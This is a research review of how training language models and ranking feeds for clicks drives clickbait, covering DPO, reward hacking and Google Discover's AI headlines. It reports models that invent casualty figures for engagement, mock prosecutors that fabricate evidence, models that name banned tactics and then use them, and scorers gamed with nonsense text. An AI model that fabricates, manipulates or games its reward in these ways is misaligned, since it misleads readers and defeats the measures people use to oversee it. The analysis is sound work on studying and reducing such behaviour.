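- the engagement signal alone, at several strengths
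- the engagement signal at each of those strengths, with a clickbait penalty at several strengths

A publisher could make headlines more restrained either by adding a clickbait penalty or by optimising less hard for clicks. Varying the engagement signal by itself makes it possible to compare the two. If a weaker signal without a penalty gave the same number of clicks and the same amount of clickbait as a strong signal with one, the penalty would have no advantage.

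People who don't know which condition produced a headline should then compare it with the article. They should record exaggeration, implied secrecy, emotional distortion and missing essential facts separately, since reducing one could increase another. The clickbait scorer that steered the system should not also be used to evaluate it, because the system might have learned only to get low scores from it. Yang and Klein took a similar precaution when they made translations more formal, measuring formality with a second classifier trained on text about a different subject.

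This part of the experiment could be fairly small. If 20% of the base model's headlines were clickbait and the engagement signal raised that to 30%, about 290 headlines in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided each headline came from a different article.

Measuring clicks takes more readers. To detect a 10% increase in clicks, from 1.40% to 1.54% of views, researchers would need about 116,000 views per condition, and more if the effect varied a lot between articles. A large news site could run a randomised test of this size, but it would have to show some readers headlines that the researchers expected to mislead them. Editors could remove false or harmful headlines before the test, as long as the researchers still counted them as outputs of the condition that produced them. A simulated news feed, like the one Bago and colleagues used, would allow participants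 to give consent and learn the facts afterwards, though their clicks would be a weaker guide to ordinary behaviour.

The first comparison is between the engagement signal alone and the unguided base model. If the signal produced no more clickbait, the claim that clickbait emerges without a penalty would fail for that system, unless the base model's safety training was suppressing the clickbait. Repeating the test with a model without that training would help to settle this. The second comparison is between the penalised headlines and the base model's. If readers clicked more often on the penalised ones, and the judges found no more clickbait in them, the experiment would have produced a system that gains readers without misleading them, which the rewriting study did not.

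## Language models trained on audience response

The engagement signal in the headline rewriting study came from clickbait that a model had been asked to write. Other researchers have trained language models on the choices of an audience, either people clicking on real headlines or other models simulating readers. Training usually made the models' output more popular with that audience, but several models also became more sensational or less truthful.

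Publishers' options depend on why a model writes clickbait. If readers strongly prefer clickbait, the model will learn this from their choices, and a publisher who wants honest headlines will have to give up clicks. If readers prefer it only slightly and training exaggerates the preference, better training could remove much of the clickbait with little loss of clicks. Competition could also be a cause, because a model that learns only from winning headlines will copy whatever helped them win, whether or not it was true.

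### Direct preference optimisation

A common way to train a model on A/B test results is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of texts in which one beat the other. For headlines, each pair is the winner and loser of a test.

Older methods work in two stages. Developers train a scoring model to predict which text will win, then train the language model to get high scores, with the weight β limiting how far it moves from its starting point. DPO pursues the same goal in one stage, using the fact that the model with the best balance of score and movement has a simple form:

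new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score / β)

The change in a headline's probability therefore indicates its score. The usual scoring model also assumes that the chance of headline A beating headline B depends only on the gap between their scores:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

DPO replaces the scores in the formula with the changes in probability, so it needs no separate scoring model. It then adjusts the language model so that the formula gives the recorded winners the highest possible chance of winning.

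A low β can turn a moderate preference among readers into an overwhelming one in the model. Suppose readers prefer A to B four times out of five, or odds of 4 to 1. To match that preference, DPO has to multiply A's probability relative to B's by 4^(1/β). That factor is 4 if β is 1, 16 if β is 0.5, and about a million if β is 0.1.

DPO can also overshoot this target. Its standard form records which headline won but not by how much, so a win by seven clicks counts as much as a win by hundreds. The model can always fit such a pair slightly better by making the winner more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a tendency to overfit the training pairs and handle unfamiliar text badly. It links this to reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that defeats the measure's purpose.

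*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) tests different β values in machine translation. For Chinese to English, a model trained with β at 0.1 ended with a KL divergence of 174 from its starting point, compared with 68 at 0.2 and 41 at 0.9. Only the model with β at 0.1 showed reward hacking. Raising β or including ties in the training data generally prevented reward hacking, although one French-to-English model trained with ties still showed it with β at 0.5. Ties could be useful for headlines too, since many Upworthy tests had no clear winner.

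### Why "shocking" took over

Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025), in *Why it Works*, set out to improve on this kind of training for marketing content. The latest abstract of their project, *From What Works to Why It Works*, covers 23,437 headlines from A/B tests. Standard fine-tuning raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%, increased hyperbole and narrowed the model's vocabulary. In slides presented in February 2026, based on DPO and the Upworthy archive, Sudhir reported that the model overused the five most common words and almost stopped using those outside the top 500.

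This is much better evidence than the rewriting study, because the training signal came from real clicks. Counting a word doesn't show that it misleads, since some stories are shocking. But the model used the word in fewer than one headline in a hundred before the training, and it is hard to believe that the word fit nearly half of the stories.

A modest reader preference for the word could have produced this increase. Going from 0.7% to 43.7% multiplies the odds of seeing "shocking" in a headline by about 110. If β were 0.1, the DPO formula would give that increase when headlines with the word beat comparable ones without it 62% of the time, and a 55% win rate would raise the word's share to about 5%. If β were 0.5, the win rate would have to be 91% to give the same increase.

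The tests also can't show how readers would respond to the trained model's output as a whole. They compared headlines on a site where "shocking" was one word among many, and readers might tire of it if it appeared in every second headline. A model that learns from single comparisons can't learn the effect of that repetition.

### Training on reasons as well as results

In *Improving GenAI Content by Teaching AI the Why* (2026), Sudhir blames the drift towards clickbait on training on outcomes alone. An A/B test shows which wording gets more clicks but not why. The remedy is to give the model a set of tested hypotheses about why headlines succeed, which the project calls a knowledge block, or K.

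Another language model generates the hypotheses from a small batch of headline pairs. Each hypothesis is a possible reason why the winners won, such as that they opened a curiosity gap, built the story around a protagonist or included details that mattered to the audience. Many will be wrong, so the researchers check whether each one improves the generated headlines across the full training data, then search for the combination that works best. The headline model trains on A/B results as before, but with the selected hypotheses to guide it. K influences the direction in which the model moves, and β still limits how far.

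One plausible reason this helps is that it gives the model another way to fit a win. Suppose a winning headline has both a clear protagonist and the word "shocking". Ordinary DPO makes both more likely. A model that already has a hypothesis about protagonists can fit the result by relying more on that hypothesis, so the win need not increase its reliance on the word "shocking".

Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines in 38% of judgments and those from standard fine-tuning in 31.5%, and favoured neither in the rest. *From What Works to Why It Works* also reports less clickbait, less hyperbole and a wider vocabulary, although the method explicitly targets none of these. The gains were largest with little training data, which fits the idea that standard training picks up coincidences, since these have more influence in a small set of tests.

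The researchers also tried a direct penalty for clickbait, human expertise, a language model's existing knowledge, and four other systems for generating hypotheses. None of these improved every measure. The penalty may still have reduced clickbait while making the headlines worse in another way, such as appeal or variety.

These results support part of Aperstein and colleagues' claim. Clickbait increased when a model learned from clicks without a clickbait penalty, even though DPO's β restrained how far the model moved from its reference model. But the model with the hypotheses had no penalty either, and it wrote less clickbait, so a penalty is not the only way to reduce it. The comparison also comes closer than the rewriting study to showing that appealing headlines need not be clickbait, although it relies on evaluator preferences rather than clicks.

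### Posts written for simulated readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, replaced the audience with a language model. They trained two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news articles. Each model has about 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

The social media task is the closest to headline writing. Each model wrote two posts about an article from CNN or the *Daily Mail*. The prompt asked for a post that would get the most likes while "staying faithful to the facts". Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then simulated 20 readers with different biographies, each of whom chose which post to like. The readers saw the posts but not the article, so they could not easily notice an invented detail.

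El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate whichever of two posts most readers chose, along with the reasoning it had written before that post. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what the readers would think of both posts.

Qwen trained with text feedback wrote posts that beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. In one case, the article reported at least 78 deaths from a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote 80.

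"Disinformation" here means only figures that were not in the article. GPT-4o checked each post for such figures, so it would miss a false suggestion made without numbers. El and Zou compared its answers with human judgments on 20 posts, and the two matched on 18. A 10% error rate would matter a lot here, because GPT-4o found disinformation in fewer than 5% of posts.

Llama's posts also became more popular, but their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou then repeated the experiments with readers described by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a town or the country, and the results varied again.

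| Model and training | Readers | Gain in win rate (points) | Posts with unsupported figures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Biographies | 5.4 | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Qwen, text feedback | Biographies | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Demographics | 2.4 | 2.70% → 2.38% |
| Qwen, text feedback | Demographics | 5.7 | 2.70% → 4.79% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Biographies | 2.8 | 7.78% → 6.64% |
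| Llama, text feedback | Biographies | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Demographics | 5.1 | 5.86% → 4.39% |
| Llama, text feedback | Demographics | 5.8 | 5.86% → 5.66% |

Every trained model gained readers, but in five of the eight cases its posts contained fewer unsupported figures. Some of these changes are probably noise. Before training, a model has not learned from either audience, so its rate should be about the same for both. Yet Qwen's was 1.66% in one set of experiments and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. If chance can produce gaps of one or two points, Llama's apparent improvement may not be real. Qwen's rise to 4.79% under text feedback is less likely to be noise, since it happened with both audiences.

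Populist language in the campaign statements increased more consistently, rising in all eight comparisons. With the biographical readers and rejection fine-tuning, the share of statements containing it rose from 26.7% to 30.0% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 24.5% for Llama. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions warned of the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. Such language resembles the emotional wording of clickbait more than an invented casualty figure does.

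El and Zou tested only Llama's sales pitches on people. Participants saw pitches for 49 products and chose the trained model's version 520 times out of 925 (56.2%). So training on simulated customers can make a text more persuasive to real ones, but the result doesn't show that real readers would reward the posts with invented figures. El and Zou acknowledge that people might know the facts from elsewhere and penalise fabrication.

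### Scores that reward nonsense

A model can also get a high score by writing text that would appeal to nobody. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *Clickbait?*, when they built a system to write sensational Chinese headlines. They trained a scorer to distinguish between published headlines that had attracted many comments and plainer ones written by a summarising program. Its results matched human judgements on only 65% of test headlines, compared with about 50% for guessing. When they rewarded a model for high scores, one of its outputs scored 0.99996 out of 1 and read, in translation, "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction".

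To prevent such nonsense, Xu and colleagues combined the reward with training to imitate published headlines, giving imitation more weight when the published headline was already sensational. Annotators then called the system's headlines sensational 60.8% of the time, compared with 42.6% for the ordinary summariser and 57.8% for headlines people had written for the same articles. The model had learned familiar devices, such as adding "In Serious Trouble!" to a story about faulty Nikon cameras. But Xu and colleagues designed the reward to produce sensational headlines, so the result doesn't show that seeking attention would produce them by itself.

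Meta ran into a similar problem on a much larger scale. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model called AdLlama to rewrite advertisements. They built a second model to score its rewrites, using about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their main text. On new pairs, the scoring model picked the ad with more clicks only 57% of the time. As AdLlama's training continued, its scores kept rising, but its text eventually became irrelevant or repetitive.

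Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by stopping at an earlier version of the model, which they chose using a second scorer trained on different data and a small number of human judgments. They also penalised long texts and movement away from the original model. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, those who had AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view than those who had a model that only imitated good ads. The study mainly measured clicks, views and how many ads people made, and these measures cannot show whether the wording became more misleading. The study does show that a scorer barely better than chance can change what a model writes enough to affect how often readers click.

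Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, used its scorer more cautiously. It emails users about posts they might like, and traditionally used the first few words of the post as the subject line. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) first asked ChatGPT to write better subject lines. For a post about a petition, it wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", which got only 56% as many clicks as the original, "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". Zeng and colleagues think the new line sounded like marketing. The original also broke off before saying what the petition was for, which may have accidentally created a curiosity gap.

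Zeng and colleagues then told ChatGPT to extract the most interesting part of each post without editing it. A scorer trained on earlier click tests chose between that extract and the post's opening words. This method raised visits to Nextdoor by 1% compared with always using the opening words. Using ChatGPT's extracts without the scorer lowered visits by 2.8%, and letting ChatGPT write lines from scratch lowered them by 6.5%.

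In one case the scorer chose "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car" over "Good morning neighbors." The chosen line is emotional, but the emotion was the neighbour's own. Zeng and colleagues describe the scorer as a guard against subject lines that look like clickbait, though they report no measurement of this. The instruction to extract probably did more to prevent misleading lines, since training a scorer on clicks does not teach it to reject clickbait that gets clicks.

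Choosing between finished headlines also limits how far a system can drift. If a model uses "shocking" in 0.7% of its drafts, picking the better of two drafts cannot raise that above 1.4%, even if the draft with that word is always chosen. Retraining the model itself removes this limit.

### What the drift comes from

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) looked directly at which tactics a reward favours in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Another model played a juror, and the reward was the increase in the juror's estimate of the likelihood of conviction after three rounds of argument. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrication easier to identify. Against a stubborn juror, the prosecutors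 made about one fabricated claim per case at the start of training and more than six after 100 steps.

Wei and colleagues then analysed 8,800 sets of arguments to find which of 42 tactics were associated with conviction, controlling for differences between cases, models and prompts. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressuring the juror to change their mind had some of the strongest associations. Appeals to logic were also associated with conviction. The results for the manipulative tactics are the clearest support for the idea that the data reward manipulation, although the juror was a language model and the correlations don't prove that the tactics caused the convictions.

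The case that the data reward clickbait is weaker for headlines. Robertson and colleagues found only a slight advantage for negative words at Upworthy. The model that was trained with hypotheses wrote less clickbait than the standard one, and evaluators preferred its headlines, even though both models learned from the same kind of tests. If those tests mainly rewarded clickbait, a model that learned from them more effectively should have written more of it.

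An exaggerated preference explains the rise of "shocking" better than readers' tastes alone. When β is low, a modest advantage in tests is enough to produce that rise, and tastes alone can hardly explain why so many other words disappeared.

Qwen's invented figures may have a similar cause. Suppose 1.66% of its drafts contained such figures before training. Each contest involved only two drafts, so even if readers had always chosen the drafts with invented figures, at most 3.3% of the winning posts would have contained them. The rate was higher than that after training to imitate winners (3.97%), and higher still with text feedback (4.79%). Readers may have liked specific, detailed posts, so the model learned to include more details and invented some of them. The argument is only suggestive, because with the other starting rate of 2.70% the limit would be 5.3%, which is above both rates.

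The effect of competition is harder to assess. El and Zou blame it for their results, but they did not test a version of their training without it, such as one in which readers rated each post separately. The rival posts in training also came from the same model, so the contest was much like an A/B test within one publisher. Such a test would not capture the pressure on a newspaper whose competitors are gaining readers with clickbait. Llama also gained readers without inventing more figures, so the winning text isn't always the less truthful one.

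### Instructions, penalties and good examples

Asking for honesty gave little protection. El and Zou's prompts told the models to stay faithful to their sources, and Qwen's figures still got worse. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutors definitions of every acceptable and unacceptable tactic. Before training, this reduced the use of unacceptable tactics by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one, but the benefit faded as the models trained to win convictions. In some cases, the models correctly identified the prohibited tactics in their written reasoning and then used them in their arguments anyway.

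Teaching the models to recognise fabrication didn't help much either. After extra training, they could judge almost perfectly whether a claim was in the evidence, but they used about as many unacceptable tactics as before. This suggests that a model able to spot clickbait may still write it if rewarded for doing so.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each unacceptable tactic that an auditing model found, which cut the number of such tactics by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. Honest persuasion was still possible, but it was less effective. The juror's shift towards conviction grew by 27% and 26% with the penalty, compared with about 76% and 132% from rewarding conviction alone.

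Good examples reduced that loss of persuasion, at least for the larger model. When Wei and colleagues first trained it on honest arguments written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, the same penalty cut unacceptable tactics by 61%, and the gain in persuasion rose to 48%. Examples the model had written itself gave little lasting benefit. This suggests that a penalty works best when the model already has effective honest alternatives, which may also explain why hypotheses about good headlines outperformed a clickbait penalty.

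The measured reductions may be too large, because the model that identified tactics for the penalty also counted them afterwards. The prosecutors could have learned to avoid only the tactics that model could detect. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as pressuring the juror. Misrepresentation and false claims, which are closer to the faults of clickbait, were harder to remove.

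## What follows for editorial tools and recommender systems

A newsroom that uses a language model to write headlines chooses the model, the prompt, the training data and the method of testing, and an editor can stop any headline before readers see it. A recommender system, such as a news feed, selects from items that many independent publishers have written. It can influence their headlines only through which items it shows.

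### Where a newsroom can put the constraint

A newsroom that fine-tunes a model on its own A/B tests can build the constraint into training by removing misleading winners from the data or subtracting a penalty for each fault. Either method affects everything the model writes afterwards. But reviewers first have to compare thousands of old headlines with their articles, and the model learns to avoid only the faults they recognise. Telling the model to be accurate is much easier, but such instructions gave little protection once training rewarded models for winning.

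A clickbait penalty during decoding needs no retraining, and editors can adjust it, so a newspaper could be stricter with court reports than with celebrity news. But it is based on an unfinished headline, usually without reference to the article, so it may penalise strong words that the event justifies.

A check can compare the finished headline with the article. It should cover both what the headline states and what a reader would infer from it. Even a good checker cannot help if the article itself is wrong.

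Choosing the headline by clicks also magnifies the checker's mistakes. In the earlier example of 25 honest and 25 manipulative drafts, the most clicked draft was manipulative for about six articles in seven. Suppose the newsroom first applies a checker as good as the one Li and colleagues trained, which caught 88% of misleading previews and wrongly flagged 16% of honest ones. On average, 21 honest drafts and 3 manipulative drafts survive. Only one surviving draft in eight is manipulative, but the most clicked survivor will be manipulative for about 30% of articles, assuming the checker's misses are unrelated to how many clicks a headline gets. A newsroom should therefore measure a checker's errors on the headlines that win tests, since the error rate among all drafts will be much lower.

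An editor can then compare the winning headline with the article, checking one headline per story instead of fifty. Editors also know things that an automated checker may not, such as whether a missing name matters this week. In the climate headline experiment, the fact-checker rejected many headlines that a language model had passed. But an editor's approval only constrains the headlines if the editor is willing to lose clicks. Upworthy's editors controlled every headline, and the site still became known for clickbait.

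If a newsroom checks for misleading headlines only after an A/B test, it has already shown them to some readers. Checking before the test lets it use clicks to choose among acceptable headlines. The reader experiments on restrained headlines found no clear loss of interest, although the experiments were small.

### Google Discover's AI headlines

Google Discover is a personalised feed of news and other articles in the Google app and on the home screens of many Android phones. Hollister (2025) reported in The Verge article *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* that Google was replacing some publishers' headlines in the feed with its own. Google gave the headline "BG3 players exploit children" to a PC Gamer story about players of the video game Baldur's Gate 3 building an army of unkillable child characters.

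The best-known error involved an Ars Technica article about the Steam Machine, Valve's gaming computer. The original headline warned readers not to expect it to be priced like a console. Google replaced this with "Steam Machine price revealed", but the article did not reveal a price, as Android Authority noted in *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025). Google described the replacement headlines as a "small UI experiment" for some Discover users.

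Publishers who wrote such a headline themselves could have lost traffic for it. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* notes that Google's Discover rules explicitly reject clickbait. According to PC Gamer, Google insists that sites avoid phrases such as "release date revealed" when the article reveals no release date, and sites that break its rules risk a lower ranking. Google therefore had a suitable standard for headlines but either did not apply it to its own model's output or applied it badly.

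In January 2026, Google told The Verge that its AI headlines were now a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". In *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*, Hollister (2026) found fewer glaring examples of clickbait than in December but many factual errors. One AI headline, "US reverses foreign drone ban", linked to a PCMag article explaining that this was untrue. The US Commerce Department had dropped its own proposed restrictions only because another agency's action had made them redundant.

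Google maintains that these are not rewritten headlines. Its system groups stories from several outlets into a "trending topic", summarises them, and writes one headline for the group. But the card looks much like an ordinary news item. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explains that tapping the card's large picture opens the first outlet's article. According to 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’*, the warning that AI wrote the text and can make mistakes appears only after the reader taps "See more".

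This design makes it harder to decide what to check a headline against. The PCMag article mentioned that other outlets had published misleading headlines about the drone decision. If Google's system grouped any of those stories with PCMag's, checking the false headline against the whole group might have found support for it, while checking it against each linked article would have shown that PCMag's contradicted it.

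A clickbait scorer that reads only the headline would probably have done no better. "US reverses foreign drone ban" has no strong adjective, question or cliffhanger, and it resembles the Reuters headlines that Aperstein and colleagues used as examples of neutral writing.

The design also weakens one of the usual restraints on clickbait. A newspaper that misleads its readers risks losing them, but heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026) points out that readers will usually blame the publisher for a false headline in Discover. Google then takes only part of the blame for its mistakes, so it has less reason to correct them.

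#### Whether clicks caused the errors

These headlines contain some of the faults that Aperstein and colleagues describe, but nothing public shows that Google trained its model to win clicks. "User satisfaction" could mean survey answers, clicks or something else, and heise online reports that it is unclear whether or how Google measured it. Even if Google kept the feature because people clicked more, that decision would be about the feature as a whole and would not show that clicks had shaped the wording of each headline.

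Many of the replacement headlines were also less enticing than the originals. The headline of a Verge article about monitors with sharper text and more accurate colours became "New OLED Gaming Monitors Debut". A system that had learned mainly to attract attention would be unlikely to write that.

Shortening is at least as plausible a cause. In the December version, Google's headlines were roughly four words long, which left little room for qualifications. One original headline reported that an AMD graphics card had outsold a whole series of Nvidia cards at a popular German retailer. Google shortened this to "AMD GPU tops Nvidia", which turns a result from one shop into a much bigger claim. A model can exaggerate in this way without being rewarded for engagement.

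Other errors came from confusing one story with another. Hollister found a headline about a company called Leia above an article about a different company, and a headline about a graphics chip maker above a story about a memory maker. The Discover case is good evidence that AI headlines need an accuracy check before publication, but it does not support or refute the claim that optimising for attention leads to clickbait.

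#### The test in Search and later plans

In March 2026, The Verge found that Google was also changing headlines in its main search results. In one article, the writer reported that a "cheat on everything" AI tool had failed to help them cheat. Google retitled it "'Cheat on everything' AI tool". The new title was accurate, but it dropped the criticism and read more like a product listing.

Google said its test of AI-rewritten headlines was meant to match titles better to users' queries and help with "facilitating engagement with web content", according to TechRepublic's *Google's AI Is Rewriting Headlines*. This describes a goal for the product and is not evidence that Google used clicks as a training signal. Google said that any eventual launch would not use a generative model, and it told CJR for *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) that it had no plans to roll the feature out.

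In Discover, Google has moved further towards supplying the content itself. *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less* (Sharma, 2026) describes a September test of a "Dive deeper" button that opens an AI overview instead of the publisher's page. The test began with videos. On 30 November, *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026) reported that an internal roadmap described a feed that could inform people about events nobody had covered. There would be no article to check such an item's headline against, so Google would need to compare it with whatever documents or data its system had used.

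*Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026) reported on 4 December that Google Discover uses signals from Search to detect "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated material), along with an eligibility check for policy violations and poor content. Such screening is difficult when the headline is true. In January, Discover showed Hollister an unaltered Screen Rant headline, "Star Wars Outlaws Free Download Available For Less Than 24 Hours". The giveaway was for a single copy and was open only to UK residents.

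### When publishers compete for a ranking

Screen Rant's headline was a publisher's choice, and a feed that rewards clicks gives every publisher a reason to make similar choices. Immorlica and colleagues studied a game that shows how this competition can work. Each creator makes one item and decides how much quality and how many tricks to put into it. The platform shows the item with the highest engagement score among those worth a user's time. A creator's payoff is 1 if the platform shows their item and 0 if not, minus the work they put in.

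One of the paper's examples, with some values filled in, uses these formulas, where q is quality and g is the amount of trickery:

- user's benefit = 1 + q − g
- engagement = q + g
- creator's cost = q + γg

A unit of tricks adds as much engagement as a unit of quality but takes the creator only γ times the effort, where γ is less than 1. Users refuse any item whose benefit to them is below zero, so an item with q units of quality can contain at most 1 + q units of tricks.

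Creators therefore use as many tricks as users will tolerate. To use more, they have to improve quality, because users put up with more tricks in a better item. Quality and tricks then rise together, which would explain why a serious investigation can appear under a teasing headline. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for users who all have the same tolerance for tricks, provided that tricks take some effort or money. When tolerances differ, the pattern holds among items aimed at the same kind of user but not necessarily across the whole platform.

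The paper's evidence from real posts is weak. It comes from a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated how angry each tweet's author seemed. The paper treats anger as a trick and the number of likes as quality, and finds a correlation between them of 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological feeds, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But likes are a poor measure of quality, because a tweet's anger may itself attract them.

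#### Making tricks more expensive

Surprisingly, making tricks more expensive can lower the average quality of what users consume. This happens when all users have the same tolerance and tricks remain cheaper than quality. Being shown is worth 1 to a creator, so no creator will spend more than that, and when tricks cost more, less of this budget is left for quality.

The table works through the example for two creators. The last two rows show what happens when tricks cost more than quality and when the platform picks items at random. The theorem does not cover the first of these cases.

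| Cost of a unit of tricks (γ), or method | Average quality consumed | Average benefit to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | Less than 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| More than 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random choice | 0 | 1.00 |

Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would save creators the effort of working out how to game them. The table shows a problem with this advice. When tricks take no effort, quality is high but users get no benefit, because the tricks creators add cancel it out. As tricks take more effort, quality falls, yet users are better off because they meet fewer tricks. A platform that cares about its users should therefore not judge a policy by quality alone.

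The table also shows that a small increase in the cost of tricks achieves little. Raising γ from 0 to 0.5 gives users an average benefit of only 0.08. Once tricks cost more than quality, creators have no reason to use them, and the benefit jumps to 1.67. The jump is sharp because every formula in the example is linear, and the change on a real platform would probably be more gradual.

#### Engagement ranking and random choice

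Ranking by engagement can also leave users worse off than choosing items at random. Random choice gives creators no reason to invest in either quality or tricks, so in the example they make the simplest possible item, which gives users a benefit of 1. Under engagement ranking, creators make higher-quality items but add so many tricks that users would have preferred the simple ones.

This result requires that users have the same tolerance and get some value from an item made with no effort. If such an item is worth nothing to them, engagement ranking and random choice both leave users with zero benefit. If tolerances vary, Immorlica and colleagues give examples in which engagement ranking is better and others in which random choice is better. The second condition is doubtful for news, where an unresearched article may be useless, but more plausible for a friend's holiday photograph.

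A platform that wants only engagement may still have a reason to reward quality. In one of the paper's cases, ranking by quality produces more engagement than ranking by engagement. In this case, tricks take no effort, and users differ so widely in their tolerance for them that each creator has to aim at a group too small to justify much investment in quality. When users all have the same tolerance, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

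### Removing items that get too many clicks

Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, propose a ranking method that takes such strategies into account. Each item in their model has a fixed value to people who click on it, while its creator chooses how often people click by making the description more or less enticing. Creators want as many clicks as possible. The platform also wants clicks, but loses out when an item's click rate is out of line with its value. In one version, the platform's gain from showing an item is

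sv − λ(s − v)²

where s is the click rate, v is the value after the click, and λ sets the penalty for a mismatch. If λ is 5, the platform does best when the click rate is 10% higher than the value, so it prefers a moderately attractive headline to a completely flat one.

Learning each item's value and showing the best one would not prevent clickbait. The best item would appear every time, whatever its headline, so its creator would gain by making the headline as enticing as possible. Ranking items by the platform's own gain has a similar weakness. Suppose the best item has a value of 0.8 and its nearest rival 0.7. Even with a click rate of 100%, the best item gives the platform 0.60, and the rival can give at most 0.51. The best item's creator can exaggerate without limit and stay on top, although an honest headline would have given the platform 0.67.

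The remedy that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, called UCB-S, adds a threat. It works like this:

1. The platform shows the item whose value might plausibly be the highest, given what it has learned so far.
2. It records whether the user clicks and, if so, how valuable the item turned out to be.
3. It calculates margins of error for the item's click rate and value.
4. If the click rate is clearly too high or too low for the value, the platform removes the item permanently.

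If the platform removes every item, it shows them all at random. The margins make the platform very unlikely to remove an honest item by chance.

The creators of the best items have the most to lose, so they stay closest to the click rate the platform wants. Weaker items can exaggerate more, because the platform shows them less often and has less evidence against them. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the platform's average loss per showing shrinks towards zero as the number of showings grows, whichever stable set of strategies the creators settle on. They also prove that no method can always do much better.

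In a simulation, four creators started with click rates of 100% and adjusted them after each of 20 rounds of 50,000 showings. Under UCB-S, the best creator moved close to the desired rate, while the others remained further away. Under a standard algorithm without the threat of a penalty, all four stayed near 100%. UCB-S did worse than the standard algorithm at first because it caught so many creators exaggerating that it had to show items at random.

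News headlines would be a harder case. At a click rate of 1.4%, detecting a headline that attracts a tenth more clicks than it should would require more than 10 million showings under the paper's formula. Statistics designed for low click rates would require far fewer, but many articles would still be out of date before the platform had enough evidence. The platform could pool the evidence for each publisher, but permanently removing a publisher would be a drastic punishment, and the model does not cover publishers who change their behaviour over time.

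The method also requires a measure of value after the click, so it can discourage clickbait that disappoints people but not deception they never notice.

### What YouTube and Facebook changed

Platforms have tried simpler versions of both ideas, changing what the ranking measures and penalising particular tactics. In a 2012 post, *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that recommendations designed to increase views had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, including those with sexualised thumbnails, whether or not people watched them. It switched to a system based on watch time, which favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session.

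YouTube says in a later account, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, that views fell by 20% immediately after the switch. The 2012 post reports that watch time rose immediately, though it gives no figure. The drop in views suggests that many earlier clicks had led to videos people did not want, though not necessarily because of misleading titles.

Creators soon tried to exploit the new measure. Some shortened their videos so viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others made longer ones, hoping to collect more minutes. YouTube replied that neither would work, because the system counted a video's contribution to the whole session.

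Watch time was also a flawed measure. YouTube acknowledges that people can regret time they spent watching, so it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. Most people don't answer these surveys, so YouTube uses a model to predict their answers and tests the predictions on real answers kept out of the training data.

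Fortune (2019) reports that YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. More recently, a YouTube director told PPC Land that no single metric is a good indicator of value. He gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. Such a video resembles a clickbait headline, but the creator gains viewing time instead of a click.

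YouTube has also penalised some kinds of content directly. In 2015, it noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's home pages and began to show them less. It reports that demoting such content raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving it alone. The gain is small, and YouTube has published few details of the comparison. Clicks may have fallen, but if the figure is right, demoting sensational content did not reduce watch time, which is evidence against the idea that sensational content always attracts more attention.

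#### Facebook's penalties for clickbait

Facebook also began by changing what it measured. El-Arini and Tang (2014) announced in *News Feed FYI* that the feed would take into account how long people spent away from Facebook after clicking a link, since a quick return suggested that they had not found what they wanted. The feed would also compare clicks with likes and comments, on the theory that people seldom discuss an article that disappointed them.

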